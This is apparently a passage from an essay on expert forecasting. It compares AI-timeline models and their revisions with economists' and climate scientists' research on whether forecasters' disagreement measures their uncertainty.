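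The August update includes a version of the model simple enough to work out by hand. It starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift was 2, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that the Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

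| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Date of the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | Spring 2030 |

The alternatives come from the update itself. Surveys of Anthropic's staff, corrected for one unusually strong model, imply a doubling time of about 3.5 months. The full model gives a required uplift of 32, and Kokotajlo considers 1.04 roughly the lowest plausible value for current uplift. Disagreement about how much AI helps programmers today can thus move the date by two years, even among people who agree about the rest. Researchers can now settle that question with experiments.

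None of these changes tests the assumption that uplift grows exponentially. Lifland and colleagues therefore also estimated the date from the length of the tasks AI can complete and from AI companies' revenue. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave similar dates, which they found somewhat encouraging, though they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. The three methods also share the rest of the model, so they could agree even if that part is wrong.

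### Adjusting for what the model leaves out

Each author adjusts the model's output by judgement, and the adjustments show how much they trust it. Kokotajlo changed the date by only a month and became slightly more confident, because several methods had agreed. Lifland moved the dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. Lifland had done the same with an earlier model, preferring 2030 for a similar milestone when the model's median was December 2028. In August, Lifland thought 2030 looked closer to the truth.

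Halstead's adjustment is the easiest to express in numbers. Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%. Those figures follow from giving the model a 20% chance of being wrong and, if it is wrong, giving the milestone a 20% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035. Halstead didn't describe the adjustment this way, but the calculation shows how a modest doubt about a model's structure can widen a range by decades.

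With the August update, the authors also realised that they had never agreed on whether their forecasts should allow for governments slowing AI down. Their supporting material implied that the forecasts did, but some of the authors had assumed that they didn't. Even in a small team with a shared model, some of the earlier disagreement may have come from answering different questions rather than from different inputs or model structure.

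### When the model missed

The model failed a test in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the version of the model with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a factor that high by November at less than 4%.

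The authors first kept the model and its inputs but discarded every simulation that didn't match the new estimate. The median date for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers, became February 2027. The date moved later when the simulations also had to match a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, because faster growth between May and November was then less likely.

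This filtering assumes that the model's structure is right and that reality followed one of its unlikely paths. A miss of this size is also evidence against the structure. Suppose someone was 90% sure of the model, which gave the result a 4% chance, and thought the result had a 20% chance if the model was wrong. After seeing the result, they should be only 64% sure of the model. Lifland and colleagues considered both wrong inputs and missing mechanisms as explanations, but couldn't firmly conclude which caused the miss.

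A third possibility is that the measurement was inaccurate. METR said it would not be surprised if the true rate of progress were from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Filtering for a factor of exactly 1.7 leaves out that uncertainty, so the resulting range of dates is too narrow even if the model is perfect.

Because the authors were unsure of the filtered model's structure, they compared it with several simpler ones. One extended the recent trend in AI's "research taste" (its skill at choosing which experiments to run) and gave a date of July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertain inputs. Other extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. All the authors then forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo's model had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before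 2029.

Their estimates still differed on the next step, ranging from 35% to 65% for the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The methods also make different predictions that people can soon check. If AI's contribution to the pace of progress keeps rising through early 2027 as fast as the filtered simulations imply, that will favour the model's account of AI speeding up its own development. If progress instead continues at its recent pace, the simpler extrapolations will have done better, and the model will need a new structure as well as new inputs.

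## What economics and climate science found when they measured both

Researchers have collected experts' ranges for AI for only a few years, but American economists have asked professional forecasters for both best guesses and distributions since 1968. The Survey of Professional Forecasters goes out every quarter to people who mostly work at banks, forecasting firms and universities. Each gives a single best guess for inflation and also divides 100% probability among preset intervals, such as 2% to 3%. The European Central Bank (ECB) runs a similar survey for the euro area. Both surveys publish their data, so researchers can compare each person's best guess with the same person's range (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022, *Surveys of Professionals*).

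### Can disagreement stand in for uncertainty?

Most economic forecasts are single numbers, so economists have often used disagreement among forecasters as a proxy for uncertainty. They have done this, for example, when studying whether uncertainty about inflation affects interest rates or the length of wage contracts.

In *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987) tested this shortcut on the American survey. The standard deviation of the point forecasts tended to be smaller than the uncertainty in the individual distributions. The shortcut could still work despite that gap, but only if disagreement and uncertainty rise and fall together. If disagreement were always a fifth as large as uncertainty, for example, economists could multiply it by five.

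Zarnowitz and Lambros found only a weak link between disagreement and uncertainty, but they had only 10 to 13 surveys for each forecast horizon. In 2003 Giordani and Söderlind found correlations of 0.46 to 0.68 and concluded that disagreement was a better substitute for uncertainty than people had thought. Even a correlation of 0.6 means disagreement accounts for only 36% of the variation in uncertainty.

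Rich and Tracy (2006), in *The Relationship between Expected Inflation, Disagreement, and Uncertainty*, applied the law of total variance to inflation surveys from 1968 to 2003. On average, uncertainty was five times as large as disagreement, or 83% of the pooled variance. At three of the four horizons, disagreement accounted for less than 10% of the movements in uncertainty. In the AI panel, Murphy and colleagues found that uncertainty made up 49% of the pooled variance.

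The link was much stronger when Rich and Tracy measured both quantities with entropy, which extends the uncertainty score used in the 2023 debate from two outcomes to many intervals. They couldn't say which result to trust. Outliers may explain part of the difference. One forecaster who expects 9% inflation when everyone else expects 3% greatly increases the variance of the point forecasts, but entropy doesn't depend on how far apart the intervals are.

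Their method may also have weakened the measured link between disagreement and uncertainty when both are expressed as variances. They calculated average uncertainty by subtracting disagreement from the variance of the pool, so a careless point forecast that adds 0.2 to measured disagreement also takes 0.2 off measured uncertainty. Still, the published version of the study, *The Relationships among Expected Inflation, Disagreement, and Uncertainty* (Rich and Tracy, 2010), finds little evidence that disagreement is a useful proxy for uncertainty.

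Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, explain when the shortcut should work. They divide each forecaster's error into a shock that hits everyone, such as an unexpected war, and an error of the forecaster's own. This gives

uncertainty = disagreement + expected variance of the shared shocks

Suppose disagreement is 1 in both a calm year and a turbulent one, but forecasters expect shared shocks to have a variance of 0.5 in the calm year and 6 in the turbulent one. Uncertainty is then 1.5 in the calm year and 7 in the turbulent one. The shortcut therefore works best over short horizons in stable times, when forecasters expect shared shocks to be small. Lahiri and Sheng found direct evidence for this account in the American survey.

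Forecasts of AI risk by 2100 are very far from those conditions. Even in much shorter forecasts, most of the experts on the AI panel underestimated progress in mathematics. The differences between their best guesses couldn't have revealed that error, because most of them shared it. Low disagreement about AI catastrophe would likewise be weak evidence that the experts had the risk about right.

### Agreement without confidence

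Professional forecasters in the euro area currently agree with each other but are unsure. The Banque de France, the French central bank, reports that they disagreed very little about inflation in 2026, which they all expected to be close to 2%. But the average forecaster's uncertainty about the coming year was in the highest tenth of results since 1999, for both inflation and economic growth. Someone who looked only at the point forecasts would have thought the outlook unusually clear. The bank thinks geopolitics and trade are the likely reasons for the uncertainty.

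That ranking depends on an adjustment for how far each forecast is from the ECB's 2% inflation target. Forecasters usually give wider ranges when they expect inflation to be far from the target, so the adjustment compares each range with the width typical of forecasts at that distance. Recent ranges are very wide for forecasts so close to the target. Using a different measure and a two-year horizon, the ECB reported that uncertainty had eased slightly in the last quarter of 2025, though it was still higher than before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The choice of scale affects who looks uncertain, as it does when AI forecasts are measured in percentage points or ratios.

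The official target probably helps explain why the point forecasts agree so closely, since it gives everyone the same sensible starting number. The 5% estimates repeated in the 2022 tournament's background material may likewise have brought forecasts of AI risk closer together, without making anyone more certain.

### The trouble with measuring ranges

In 2014 the American survey cut the width of its intervals for one measure of inflation from 1 percentage point to 0.5. Forecasters then needed about twice as many intervals to cover the same range, but the average number they used rose only from four to five, so the span they covered shrank from about 4 points to 2.5.

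Knüppel and Pavlova (2026), in *Survey Design and Professional Forecasters*, argue that the forecasters had not really become more confident. The same survey asked about two other measures of inflation without changing their intervals, and uncertainty about those stayed roughly constant. This is strong evidence that the change in intervals affected the answers, because all the answers come from the same survey and period.

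The finding also casts doubt on some of the earlier research. The survey had already changed its intervals in 1981 and 1992. Such changes can affect measured uncertainty but shouldn't affect point forecasts, so they could make disagreement look like a worse proxy for uncertainty than it is. Rich and Tracy had tried to solve this problem by merging narrow intervals into wide ones. Knüppel and Pavlova reply that this works only if people always describe their beliefs precisely, whatever the intervals, and the 2014 results suggest that they don't.

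A forecaster's range may also conflict with their own best guess. In *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009) found that most point forecasts were close to the middle of the forecaster's own distribution. When the two differed, the point forecast tended to give a more favourable view of the economy than the distribution did.

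Clements (2025), in *Inconsistent survey histograms and point forecasts revisited*, extended this research to 154 surveys from 1981 to 2019. The test for a conflict doesn't assume anything about where the probability lies within an interval. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that inflation will be between 2% and 3%, and a 40% chance that it will be between 3% and 4%. The mean is lowest if the probability is at the bottom of each interval, which gives 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 3%, or 2.4%. It is highest, at 3.4%, if the probability is at the top. A point forecast of 2.2% from the same person therefore can't be the mean of their distribution.

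When a forecaster's best guess and distribution conflict, Clements finds that the distribution is usually the inaccurate one. One possible reason was that forecasters update their best guess when news arrives but not their distribution. If so, conflicts should be more common when a forecaster has barely changed their distribution since the previous survey, but the data didn't support this.

So professional forecasters who answer the same survey every quarter describe their best guesses better than their uncertainty. AI experts have had far less practice, so their uncertainty ranges deserve at least as much caution.

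Rich and Tracy report, however, that some people in the survey were persistently more uncertain than others, and that accuracy also differed persistently. Disagreement about uncertainty therefore partly reflects lasting differences between people, not just noise. If several forecasters who usually give wide ranges leave a panel, its average uncertainty falls even though nobody has become more confident. To learn whether AI experts are becoming more certain, researchers should compare only people who answered both surveys.

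### Climate scientists' distributions

Climate forecasts resemble AI risk forecasts more closely than inflation forecasts do, because climate science's most important forecasts concern conditions nobody has observed. One central quantity is climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. Morgan and Keith (1995) interviewed climate scientists for *Subjective judgements by climate experts* to obtain their probability distributions for this and other quantities.

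In 2010 Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues, including Morgan and Keith, published follow-up interviews with 14 leading climate scientists. The scientists all assumed the same moderate increase in the factors that warm the planet, but their median forecasts for warming between 2000 and 2050 ranged from 0.8 °C to 1.8 °C. The widths of their distributions also varied considerably. For some pairs of scientists, the middle halves of the two distributions didn't overlap at all, so each scientist gave at most a 25% chance to a range that the other gave a 50% chance.

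Ten of the 14 scientists gave more than a 17% chance that climate sensitivity is above 4.5 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's "likely" range at the time ended at 4.5 °C and left roughly a 17% chance of higher values. A summary of the scientists' best guesses wouldn't have shown that most of them thought extreme warming more likely than the official range implied.

Yet all 14 agreed that clouds were the largest source of their uncertainty about future temperatures, so they knew where better evidence would help most. AI forecasters don't agree on the largest source of theirs. Some think the main question is how fast AI will improve, while others think it is whether people could regain control after a disaster.

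Most of the scientists expected research to reduce their uncertainty only modestly over the next 20 years. But by 2020, climate scientists had combined evidence from physical processes, recent warming and ancient climates to estimate a closely related measure of sensitivity. They gave it a two-thirds chance of being between 2.6 °C and 3.9 °C, a range about half as wide as the official 2007 range of 2 °C to 4.5 °C. Evidence from the last ice age helped lower the top of the range, because the planet should have been colder than it was if sensitivity were above 4.5 °C. Other scientists could still weigh the same evidence differently, so individual experts' ranges may not have shrunk by half.

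Climate scientists could make this progress without waiting for carbon dioxide to double because they have a physical theory that connects the last ice age to future warming. AI forecasters have no comparable theory, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, so they may find it harder to narrow their forecasts before observing a catastrophe.

Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, warns against treating experts' judgments as a cheap alternative to research. Millner, Calel and colleagues (2013), in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists’ uncertainty about climate change?*, raise a more basic doubt about whether probabilities can express climate experts' uncertainty at all. That doubt is harder to dismiss for AI, where even the possible causes are disputed.

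Climate researchers also have to decide how to combine the estimates of experts who disagree. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* weighted 22 experts by their answers to seed questions. Experts in an earlier exercise disagreed strongly about melting ice sheets. One method of combining their answers gave a high-end estimate of 84 cm of sea-level rise from the ice by 2100, while another, which accounted for how far they agreed, gave 53 cm. Estimates of AI catastrophe depend even more on the extremes, so researchers should publish each expert's distribution along with any combined figure.

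### When nobody can score the forecasts

Inflation forecasters get a result every year, so economists can check whether their ranges are the right width. Over many years, the average squared error of the mean forecast shows how uncertain forecasters should have been. Knüppel and Pavlova use such errors to recommend survey intervals that should bring reported uncertainty closer to that level. Researchers can't do the same for AI catastrophe, so they can find out that a different survey form would produce wider ranges, but not which width is right.

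Applying a correction from economics to AI forecasts would be a mistake. Multiplying the AI panel's disagreement by five, the average ratio for inflation, would give about five times the uncertainty that the panelists reported. Their ranges are probably somewhat too narrow, but data on American inflation don't show by how much.

Even economists have little evidence about how well they forecast extreme events. In 2020 the American survey had to widen its intervals for economic growth to cover the effects of pandemic lockdowns, and the widest closed interval spanned 6 percentage points. Decades of ordinary years had provided few chances to test forecasters' judgment of such an event. The pandemic also affected all the forecasters at once, so it counts as a single test regardless of how many took part.

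More news may not bring long-range forecasts together either. Ahn and Farmer (2025) find in *Disagreement About the Term Structure of Inflation Expectations* that, in normal times, forecasters' disagreement about distant inflation comes from their long-term beliefs. If AI forecasts work the same way, people could agree about next year's AI models and still disagree widely about 2100, like the opponents in the 2023 debate.

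But AI researchers can already check how much the form affects the answers. They could repeat the inflation forecasting experiment, which randomly assigned people different intervals, but ask about the number of deaths from AI by 2050.
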